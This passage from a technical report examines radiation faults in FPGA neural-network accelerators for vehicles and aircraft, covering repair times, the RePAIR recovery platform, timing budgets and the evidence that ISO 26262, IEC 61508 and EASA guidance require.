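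The next table uses 19 FIT, and the corresponding failure rate in the ChipIr neutron beam:

| Mean repair time | Time to failure at sea level | Time to failure in the beam |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4,900 years | 1.7 minutes |
| 24 hours | 2.1 billion years | 1.7 minutes |
| 15 s | 12 trillion years | 4.4 minutes |
| 25 ms | 7 quadrillion years | 27 hours |

The largest values are not credible, because some single faults make the voted output wrong. In the filter that Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues tested, the best triplicated version had 1/27 as many harmful bits as the unprotected one. If the ratio were the same for three DPUs, these faults alone would limit the mean time to failure to about 160,000 years at sea level and 54 minutes in the beam.

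On the road, reloading the configuration once a day is therefore enough to keep separate upsets from defeating the vote. Even at 40,000 feet, where Agiakatsikas and colleagues expect one upset in the fabric's memories every 1.8 months, two harmful upsets on the same flight are very unlikely. In the beam, shortening the repair time helps only down to about a second, below which faults that defeat the vote dominate. A single accelerator cannot wait for a daily reload, because every frame depends on it.

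### Errors that outlast the repair

Correcting configuration memory does not undo errors that have already spread. For example, a layer's corrupted output in DRAM will still corrupt the results of later layers.

Suppose an upset occurs just before an 8 ms inference and the scrubber needs 25 ms to find it. The wrong result reaches the braking software 17 ms before the alarm. The system could prevent this by holding back every result until the scrubber has completed another full pass. The result would then be ready after 33 ms, leaving almost none of the frame period for preparing the image and filtering the boxes.

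After the repair, software has to reset the accelerator, reload any weights or instructions that may be wrong, and repeat the inference. AMD's *Applications* (2025) says most designs need a supervisory function to decide whether to reset the application or reconfigure the device. Repair without a reset could turn an obvious fault into a persistent silent error, such as the run of 39 wrong answers in the proton test.

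*Emulated Integrity Replica* proposes to repair the internal state as well. Its software copies the accelerator's registers to DRAM at checkpoints, and a fast model on the processor recomputes selected results. If these differ from the accelerator's, a slower model simulates every gate from the last good checkpoint. Software then writes the correct state back into the fabric.

On a Zynq-7000 chip, capturing the state takes 31.46 ms, validation 39.3 ms, locating the fault 31.91 ms and writing the state back 5.7 ms. The paper describes the downtime after detection as only a few milliseconds, but locating the fault and writing the state back alone take 37.6 ms. It also says that state capture happens only after rare faults, but its method captures the state periodically so that a good checkpoint exists.

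The gate-level simulation can take much longer still. A convolutional layer that ran in 0.27 ms on the FPGA took 359 ms in simulation, so recovery could come more than ten frame periods after a checkpoint at the start of such a layer. The fault tests also flipped bits in the saved copy instead of the running accelerator, so they tested the comparison and restoration but not how a live configuration fault spreads before the next checkpoint.

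### How RePAIR recovers

Cora and colleagues' RePAIR platform detects faults during the calculation and reloads only the accelerator. It combines TinyTPU, an open-source accelerator with a 14×14 systolic array, with three copies of a small RISC-V processor. The accelerator and processors run at 100 MHz.

The array's test is a variant of the checksum method. Before a matrix multiplication, as each column of the array loads its weights, accumulators next to the array add them up. The array then processes three extra input vectors, which adds three clock cycles.

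Consider a column with the weights 3, −1 and 5. The accumulator's sum is 7. The first test vector contains only ones, so the column should also output 7. The second contains only −1, and the circuit subtracts another 1, so the output should be −8. In binary, −8 is 7 with every bit inverted. The accumulator combines these outputs with its own sum:

$$7 - 7 = 0, \qquad -8 + 7 = -1$$

A third vector of zeros checks the lowest input bit, which is 1 in both other vectors.

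If the stored 5 changes to 4, the two results become −1 and 0. They are still bitwise opposites, which suggests a corrupted weight, so software can reload the weights and try again. If the lowest output bit is instead stuck at 1, both results are 0. They are no longer opposites, so the fault is in the circuit and the configuration needs repair.

Recovery from a circuit fault works as follows:

1. The accelerator interrupts the processor and discards the instructions in its pipeline. The processor records which instruction failed.
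2. A decoupling circuit holds the accelerator's external signals steady. A controller then reads the accelerator's configuration from DRAM and writes it to the faulty region.
3. The accelerator signals that it is working again. The processor resumes from the last correct step, using input and output buffers that lie outside the reloaded region and have an error-correcting code.
4. If the fault remains after two attempts, the system reloads the whole FPGA and starts again with empty memory.

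On a ZCU102, step 2 took 10.51 ms, compared with about 15 s for a full reload. On a KCU105, a board with an older UltraScale chip, it took 13.83 ms, partly because that chip has to load a clearing configuration first.

The speedup on the ZCU102 is as high as 1,327-fold largely because the alternative takes 15 seconds. At the port speed assumed above, writing all 143 million configuration bits would take tens of milliseconds, so most of the 15 seconds presumably goes to a slow connection or the boot process. If a designer shortened these steps, partial reconfiguration would save less time, though RePAIR would still preserve the unfinished inference.

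### What RePAIR's percentages leave out

Cora and colleagues state that the inference overhead after a fault is at most 30%. This figure covers only the repeated calculations, not the reload. It applies when the system tests just the first and last multiplication of each layer, in which case it must repeat the whole layer after an alarm. But they also report an overhead of about 40% for one of the four workloads, which classifies Sentinel-2 satellite images.

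Including the reload changes the picture completely, because most of these networks are tiny:

| Workload | Normal inference | Repeated work | Inference with one repair | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.23 ms | 30% | 10.8 ms | 47-fold |
| Sentinel-2 images | 0.32 ms | 40% | 11.0 ms | 34-fold |
| Small photographs | 1.8 ms | 30% | 12.9 ms | 7-fold |
| Satellite anomalies | 29.7 ms | 30% | 49.1 ms | 1.7-fold |

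Testing every multiplication seems the better choice. It lengthens a normal inference by at most 0.6%, and repeating the failed instruction adds less than 2 µs. The reload takes 10.51 ms either way.

The paper gives an area overhead of 0.31% for fault detection, but on the ZCU102 the accelerator's lookup tables rose 9%, from 4,173 to 4,564. The 0.31% may be a share of the whole chip. Tripling the processor added another 2,173 lookup tables.

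Cora and colleagues injected 20,000 single faults into the configuration of the systolic array and ran ten inferences with each. The test detected about 94%. In a second experiment, they added faults without removing the earlier ones until something happened, with 1,000 runs for each combination of board, workload and type of bit:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Detected and repaired, with a correct result | 71.3–75.7% |
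| Wrong result without an alarm | 19.1–21.9% |
| Accelerator stopped responding | 2.5–4.9% |
| Fault remained after partial reload | 1.8–3.9% |

About one run in five ended in silent data corruption, several times the 6% that the single-fault test missed. Part of the difference may be due to where the faults occurred, since the second experiment covered the whole accelerator instead of just the array. Combinations of faults may also be harder for the test to detect. A car at sea level would rarely accumulate several upsets, but a single upset can hit the circuits outside the array.

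The test can miss errors because it multiplies the weights only by 1, −1 and 0. A damaged lookup table in the control logic might affect only real data, and a brief error during the real multiplication would leave the test results correct. Light ABFT checks the actual product and should detect more of these errors, but it needs extra adders.

### Adding repair to the time budget

To meet its deadline despite one fault, the system has to satisfy

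$$C + t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{redo}} \le D$$

where $C$ is the inference time, $t_{\text{detect}}$ the extra time until the alarm, $t_{\text{repair}}$ the time to restore the accelerator and $t_{\text{redo}}$ the time for repeated calculations. In the worst case, the alarm comes at the very end. If the system has to start over, $t_{\text{redo}}$ equals $C$.

If YOLOv3 ran on an accelerator with RePAIR's test and a repair time of 10.5 ms, detecting a fault would add almost no time. The network took about 8 ms in measurements, but its worst-case bound was 18.4 ms, or 13.8 ms with instructions in on-chip memory.

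| Inference time | Repair and full repeat | Repair and resumption |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 ms (measured) | 26.5 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 13.8 ms (bound with on-chip instructions) | 38.1 ms | 24.3 ms |
| 18.4 ms (bound) | 47.3 ms | 28.9 ms |

The network took 8 ms when measured, which leaves time to start over within the 33.3 ms frame period. However, the upper bound on its running time is 18.4 ms, and at that speed a second run would miss the deadline. A test on a quiet system could therefore suggest that repair always fits when this cannot be guaranteed. Even when it does fit, image preparation and box filtering must share the remaining time, which is at most 6.8 ms if the whole inference is repeated.

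The repair time comes from TinyTPU, a much smaller accelerator than the DPU in the timing tests (4,564 lookup tables versus 108,134). Reload times on the ZCU102 were 3.22 ms for a 6×6 array, 6.37 ms for 10×10 and 10.51 ms for 14×14, so they grew roughly with the number of multipliers. If this trend continued, a 32×32 array would need about 46 ms, but the repair can take at most 17.3 ms if an 8 ms network has to be rerun in full.

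The DPU also lacks RePAIR's test. If the system relied on a scrubber with a detection time of 25 ms, an 8 ms inference would take about 41 ms, including correction and a full repeat. The scrubber corrects a frame far faster than RePAIR reloads an accelerator, but its slow detection cancels this advantage.

Resuming from an intermediate result would help the DPU too. A designer could split the network into chunks, as Aromolo and colleagues did for scheduling, and repeat only the failed chunk. A bound of 18.4 ms and a repair time of 10.5 ms leave 4.4 ms for the repeat. If splitting added no time, five equal chunks would take 3.7 ms each, so repeating one would fit, but each chunk would need its own check.

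Networks that share the accelerator also have to wait during the repair, so their response-time bounds must include the repair and the repeated work, even if the fault occurred during another network's inference. The reload also reads from DRAM, which can delay accelerators that are still working.

### When repair takes too long

Even with instant repair, a network with an 18.4 ms bound would miss the deadline if it had to start over, because two inferences take 36.8 ms. A spare accelerator that starts only after the alarm would also finish too late. Two copies therefore have to process each frame in parallel, each with its own checksum. If one raises an alarm, the system uses the other's result after 18.4 ms and repairs the faulty copy in the background. Antunes and Podobas also describe voting systems with spare copies that replace failed ones. Upsets can hit an idle spare too, so it needs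 scrubbing and regular tests.

A simpler network takes less area than a second full copy. After an alarm at 18.4 ms, it would have 14.9 ms to process the image. The MobileNet that Chen and colleagues used as a fallback would easily fit within that time at 2.6 ms, though it was less accurate than the larger network. The fallback must not run on the faulty accelerator, and its deadline has to account for the time needed to start it and fetch the image.

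For a short outage, the system can reuse its last result, as the FALCON watchdog does with its map. Suppose that repair delays one frame's result until 47.3 ms after the frame arrives. The detector normally replaces each result when its image is 51.7 ms old, but the previous result must now be used until its image is 80.6 ms old. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 m in that time, instead of the usual 0.7 m. The next frame waits 14 ms for the accelerator but can still finish 32.4 ms after it arrives, so only one result is late. Like FALCON's map, the old result omits anyone who first appears in the delayed frame.

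During a 15-second full reload, a car at 50 km/h travels 208 m and the detector misses 450 frames, so old results are useless. Braking at an assumed 5 m/s² would stop the car in about 2.8 seconds and 19 m. The simple controller that Biondi and colleagues propose could make this stop, but it needs working sensors and hardware that the reload doesn't interrupt. Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent manoeuvre, so vehicles in these situations need a backup that can keep operating.

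Before the repaired accelerator takes over, it should process test images with known results. One correct result is weak evidence that the repair worked, since many configuration faults affect only some images. The supervisor could therefore compare several live results with the fallback's before switching back. This would also reduce the rapid changes between controllers that Biondi and colleagues warn about. If the same fault returns after each reload, the hardware may be damaged, and the accelerator should stay out of use.

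## What safety standards require as evidence

The harm a failure could do determines whether 19 FIT is low enough for the road-watching detector and whether a 10.5 ms repair is fast enough. Functional safety standards sort possible harm into levels, which determine the permitted failure rate and the evidence a manufacturer must show an assessor.

### Limits on hardware failures

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, with safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. The rules for large aeroplanes limit how often a failure may occur, depending on its effect. DO-254, known in Europe as ED-80, governs how rigorously engineers must develop aircraft hardware, with level A the strictest.

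| Field | Level | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, continuous operation | SIL 2 | 1,000 FIT |
| | SIL 3 | 100 FIT |
| | SIL 4 | 10 FIT |
| Road vehicles | ASIL B or C | 100 FIT |
| | ASIL D | 10 FIT |
| Large aeroplanes | Major effect, level C | 10,000 FIT |
| | Hazardous effect, level B | 100 FIT |
| | Catastrophic effect, level A | 1 FIT |

Each limit covers a complete function, so it has to be divided among the camera, chip, power supply and brakes. At sea level, an unprotected DPU with 19 to 32 FIT would use a fifth to a third of a 100 FIT limit. At 40,000 feet, where the neutron flux can be 500 times higher, 32 FIT would become 16,000 FIT, which is too high even for a failure with a major effect.

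European space projects follow the ECSS standards, whose safety rules specify how many failures a system must tolerate rather than a maximum failure rate. No single failure may have critical or catastrophic consequences, and no combination of two independent failures may have catastrophic consequences. If a silent error in an accelerator could endanger a crew, the accelerator needs protection no matter how rare upsets are.

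The rates in the table apply only to random hardware failures, such as upsets and worn-out parts. A late result caused by a busy memory is a systematic failure, because it recurs under the same conditions. The standards set no permitted rate for systematic failures but require engineers to prevent them through analysis, testing and controlled development. A manufacturer therefore can't count FALCON's late frames against a FIT budget.

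For timing, ISO 26262 requires an upper estimate of execution time and evidence that programs on the same chip don't disturb each other. AMC 20-193, the European guidance on multicore processors in aircraft, requires applicants to identify every shared resource through which one program can slow another, and to verify that their countermeasures work. On a Zynq chip, these resources would include the DRAM banks, the shared cache and the AXI interconnect.

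### How much the checks must catch

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a system's checks detect. If $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures and $c$ the coverage, the remaining rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{rest}} = (1 - c)\,\lambda$$

A safety mechanism must detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 defines this interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

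ISO 26262 also limits the proportion of faults that can cause harm. Its single-point fault metric is

$$M = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{rest}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the rate of all faults in safety-related hardware, including harmless ones. The metric has to reach 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. For an unprotected DPU, the result depends heavily on which configuration bits the engineer includes:

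| Bits in the total | Total rate | Harmful rate | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential bits of the DPU | 142 FIT | 19 FIT | 86% |
| All configuration bits on the chip | 340 FIT | 19 FIT | 94% |

The same circuit passes the ASIL B threshold if the calculation counts all of the chip's bits, but only because most of those bits have no effect on the circuit. An assessor should reject that calculation, since unused bits are not safety-related hardware.

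IEC 61508 uses a similar ratio, the safe failure fraction, but its 2010 edition excludes failures that have no effect, so only the harmful flips count. A watchdog would catch the timeouts, which made up about 8% of the harmful flips in the tests by Buccellato and colleagues. Under the standard's usual method, a complex component with a fraction below 60% can't perform a safety function on its own at any SIL. A fraction between 90% and 99% is enough for SIL 2, or for SIL 3 with one redundant channel.

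If the checker itself fails unnoticed, the next fault in the accelerator goes undetected. ISO 26262 therefore has a second metric for such latent faults, with a threshold of 90% for ASIL D. The heartbeat signal of AMD's older scrubber is one way to check a checker.

### From a braking requirement to the accelerator

Suppose that a driverless car must send a braking command within 150 ms of a pedestrian becoming visible, and that this function has level ASIL D. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.1 m in that time. All the shares in this budget are invented except the DPU's, which is the 18.4 ms bound for YOLOv3:

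| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 33.3 ms |
| Exposure and transfer | 15.0 ms |
| Image preparation | 10.0 ms |
| Inference on the DPU | 18.4 ms |
| Box filtering | 4.9 ms |
| Decision and braking command | 10.0 ms |
| Reserve for handling a fault | 58.4 ms |
| Total | 150.0 ms |

The worst moment for a fault in the accelerator is just before the first inference ends, 76.7 ms after the pedestrian appears. If the hazardous event is a braking command issued more than 150 ms after the pedestrian appears, the fault-tolerant time interval is 73.3 ms. Filtering and the braking command take 14.9 ms of this, which leaves the 58.4 ms reserve for detecting the fault and producing a correct result.

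An accelerator with a built-in check, a 10.5 ms repair and a full repeat would need 28.9 ms to recover. If a scrubber instead takes 25 ms to find the upset, detection, correction and a full repeat would take 43.6 ms. Both recoveries fit within the reserve, even though the first inference and the recovery together take at least 47.3 ms, which is longer than the 33.3 ms frame period. A deadline derived from the vehicle can therefore be longer than one based on the frame rate. A full reload takes 15 seconds, which is far too long, so the backup controller would have to take over within the reserve.

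With the slow scrubber, a wrong result can also reach the brakes before the alarm and stop the car for a pedestrian who isn't there. Needless braking is a separate hazard with its own time interval, so the designer has to check both hazards.

The failure-rate limit for ASIL D is 10 FIT. If the accelerator gets a tenth of it, its share is 1 FIT. The required coverage is then

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{1}{19} \approx 94.7\% \quad \text{or} \quad c \ge 1 - \frac{1}{32} \approx 96.9\%,$$

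depending on whether the engineer starts from fault injection or from the neutron beam. Light ABFT, with its measured 97.4%, would meet both requirements. RePAIR's test, at about 94%, would narrowly miss them. But those coverage figures apply to faults in the multiplier array, not in the whole accelerator, and the DPU has neither check.

### Unfinished rules for neural networks

The older standards assume that engineers write down what a system should do and trace each requirement to a part of the design. That assumption fails for a trained network, which gets its behaviour from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the usual measure of test thoroughness, which records the parts of the code the tests have run, also fails because a single image can exercise every neuron.

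Standards bodies are adding rules for this, many of which are still drafts:

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | First edition, December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Technical report, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | Part 3 in committee draft in April 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Comments closed in March 2026 |

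ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024) complements ISO 26262 and covers harm from a network's wrong outputs as well as from design errors and hardware faults. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024) describes risk factors and methods. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, and engineers will have to use it together with the existing safety standards (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The comment period for the part with application examples ended on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*).

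The most important new aviation standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the end of 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal, and that a second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA also published a third version of its guidance in June and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

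The March 2024 version of the guidance already contains detailed objectives for implementing a trained network on hardware. In it, EASA expects existing hardware guidance, such as AMC 20-152A, to cover FPGAs, but says GPUs "and other AI accelerators" need new guidance because of complex interference and unpredictable pipelines. This favours FPGAs. A FINN pipeline is ordinary custom logic, but the DPU falls into both groups because it is an instruction-driven AI accelerator implemented in an FPGA. An applicant should agree with EASA which guidance applies to the DPU before choosing it.

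### Is the deployed network the one that engineers tested?

The network in the car is an 8-bit version of the one engineers trained, and it runs on different hardware. EASA's guidance requires applicants to document the effect of quantisation and pruning, set tolerances for differences between the trained and deployed networks, and evaluate the deployed network on the test data. It lists latency, worst-case execution time and memory among the requirements for this step.

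The comparison is clearer in two stages. The first is between the trained network and its 8-bit version, where differences are inevitable and the engineer has to show that they are acceptable. A small average difference is not enough, because a slight drop in one score can remove the bounding box around a pedestrian. Clipping large activations, as Que and colleagues did, also belongs in this stage because it deliberately changes the network.

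The accelerator should produce exactly the same numbers as an 8-bit model on a desktop computer if both use the same rounding rules. Any difference then indicates an error in the compiler, the circuit or the model. Finding no difference in 10,000 images shows only that fewer than about 0.03% of similar images would produce one. At 30 frames per second, that could still be one frame every two minutes. Comparing the output of every layer gives stronger evidence than comparing only the final bounding boxes, because later layers can hide an error.

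Some of this testing has to happen on the final hardware. EASA's guidance calls for tests on the target platform, first by itself and then connected to the sensors and the rest of the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise explain that checking software and hardware items separately cannot establish that the deployed network matches the trained one.

Developers also need evidence for their tools. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is trustworthy, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. ISO 26262 and DO-254 apply a similar principle to compilers and circuit design tools. The format of compiled DPU networks is undocumented, so an engineer can't inspect the compiler's output and has to rely on testing it.

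Even with an open design, engineers still need to check the tools. Synthesis software often merges identical circuits to save area, so it may delete two of three redundant copies unless the engineer tells it not to. The source code would still contain all three copies, but a fault-injection campaign on the final configuration would reveal the mistake.

### Matching the evidence to the requirements

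| Requirement | Evidence | Main gap for the DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Results arrive on time | Response-time bound from camera to command | Memory delays come from measurements on a quiet system |
| Other programs don't disturb inference | Memory budgets and stress tests | Processor traffic bypasses regulators in the fabric |
| Dangerous faults are rare | Beam tests, vendor data on upset rates | Results depend on the network and on the definition of harm |
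| Checks detect faults in time | Fault injection with all checks active | The DPU has no built-in check on its results |
| The deployed network matches the trained one | The same test data on both | No access to the compiler's internal steps |
| Tools introduce no errors | Qualification or independent checks | Undocumented compiled format |

Beam tests measure the failure rate, while fault injection measures coverage, the share of harmful faults that the checks catch. A claim of 99% coverage would require the checks to catch about 300 harmful faults without a miss. If the share of injected faults that are harmful matches what Buccellato and colleagues measured, this takes roughly 2,200 injections, a small number compared with published campaigns. It is harder to inject faults into every circuit on the path, such as the interconnect and the checker itself.

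### What engineers can do about the gaps

The first gap is that outsiders can't review a closed-source accelerator. AMC 20-152A has objectives for ready-made circuit designs bought from other companies, so it doesn't exclude closed designs in principle. But the applicant still needs enough data from the supplier to justify using them. Thousands of successful inferences show that the DPU usually works, but they don't rule out a rare faulty state in its control logic.

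Open accelerators allow such a review because an engineer can read the code from FINN or hls4ml, add voters between the stages and simulate individual registers. However, open-source developers don't have to follow DO-254 or ISO 26262, so the engineer has to supply the missing requirements, reviews and tests. This seems feasible for a small dataflow network but much harder for a general-purpose accelerator.

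Monitoring can check the assumptions behind measured timing bounds. The bus monitor that Restuccia and Biondi propose would detect memory delays that exceed their assumed values. EASA's guidance adds monitors that check whether the input lies within the conditions the network was designed for, and whether the output is plausible and sufficiently certain. Such monitors raise an alarm for violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't prove that alarms will be rare or that a plausible output is correct.

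The second gap is Linux, which starts each inference and collects the result. In the architecture of Biondi and colleagues, only the hypervisor and the real-time domain need certification. A separate monitor in the hypervisor detects crashes in the Linux domain. This arrangement stops a software error in Linux from overwriting the backup controller, but it does not by itself prevent Linux from slowing that controller by competing for shared DRAM. Both domains also depend on the same power supply and clock.

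The backup controller is meant to keep the vehicle safe for any sensor input, which would allow the manufacturer to leave the networks out of certification entirely. A "functional monitor" decides when to switch to it, based on simpler sensors and the networks' commands. Biondi and colleagues say that designing this monitor is probably the hardest open problem, because existing methods may not suit complex vehicles or may switch so often that the networks become useless. They suggest using a small neural network as the monitor, one whose behaviour engineers can verify fully, since recognising a bad command may be easier than computing a good one.

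A monitor may be enough to keep steering safe, because it can check whether a command would take the car out of its lane. It is doubtful that a monitor is enough when the camera network misses a pedestrian, because it can recognise the failure to brake only if it detects the pedestrian by other means, such as radar. The car's safety therefore still depends on the network unless radar can detect pedestrians reliably, in which case the network adds comfort rather than safety.

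Regulators may also not accept that the network can stay outside certification. TR 5469 explicitly covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not reduce the rigour required of a machine-learning component just because it is a small part of a larger system. The agency will initially accept only networks trained before deployment, and only in systems whose machine-learning part contains nothing at level A or B.

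### Changing the accelerator in service

Reloading the same configuration after an upset is a repair, and the engineer has to show that the system loads the right file, that the reload does not disturb the rest of the chip, and that the accelerator works afterwards. Loading a new network or circuit changes the product and invalidates part of the evidence.

How much verification must be repeated after a network changes depends on the design. If only the weights change, the DPU's circuit stays the same and its timing probably does too, but the network's behaviour must be tested again. A network with different layers also needs a new latency bound, because its memory transfers differ. The fault-injection results may still apply, since 14 networks responded similarly to the same configuration faults. In a dataflow accelerator that builds weights into its circuits, even a change of weights requires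 a new circuit, which must go through timing checks and fault injection again.

If an unchanged network is moved to new hardware, most of the evidence about training should remain valid under EASA's guidance, but the objectives for implementation apply again. A manufacturer that replaces the DPU with AMD's newer NPU could keep its training records but would have to repeat the work on timing, faults and equivalence.

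### Approved functions and qualified chips

A certificate for a chip or a design tool can give an applicant failure rates, a list of permitted uses and evidence about how it was developed. It does not cover the system built with that chip or tool, so the applicant still has to show that the particular network, circuit and vehicle meet their requirements.

The Space DPU illustrates the difference, because it was tested on the ground as a prototype and not qualified as a flight system. Vidmar and colleagues designed it for the XQRKU060, a space-grade AMD FPGA that tolerates a radiation dose of more than 100 krad, but ran their proton test on a commercial evaluation board with a related, smaller chip. The scrubber corrected more than 500 configuration upsets in each group of runs. Fault-aware training reduced the share of changed classifications from 5.6% to 2.2%, which is still far too high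 for a function that a crew's safety depends on.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function that has come closer to approval, though it runs in software rather than on an FPGA. Collins Aerospace uses a small neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration chose this function as a trial because it is assigned design assurance level D and the pilot chooses the altitude.

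Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the agency then agreed on a method for demonstrating compliance, and the agency approved it. Approval of the method does not in itself establish that a product complies. It also has little bearing on a pedestrian detector, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, but a driverless car has no one to notice a missed pedestrian.
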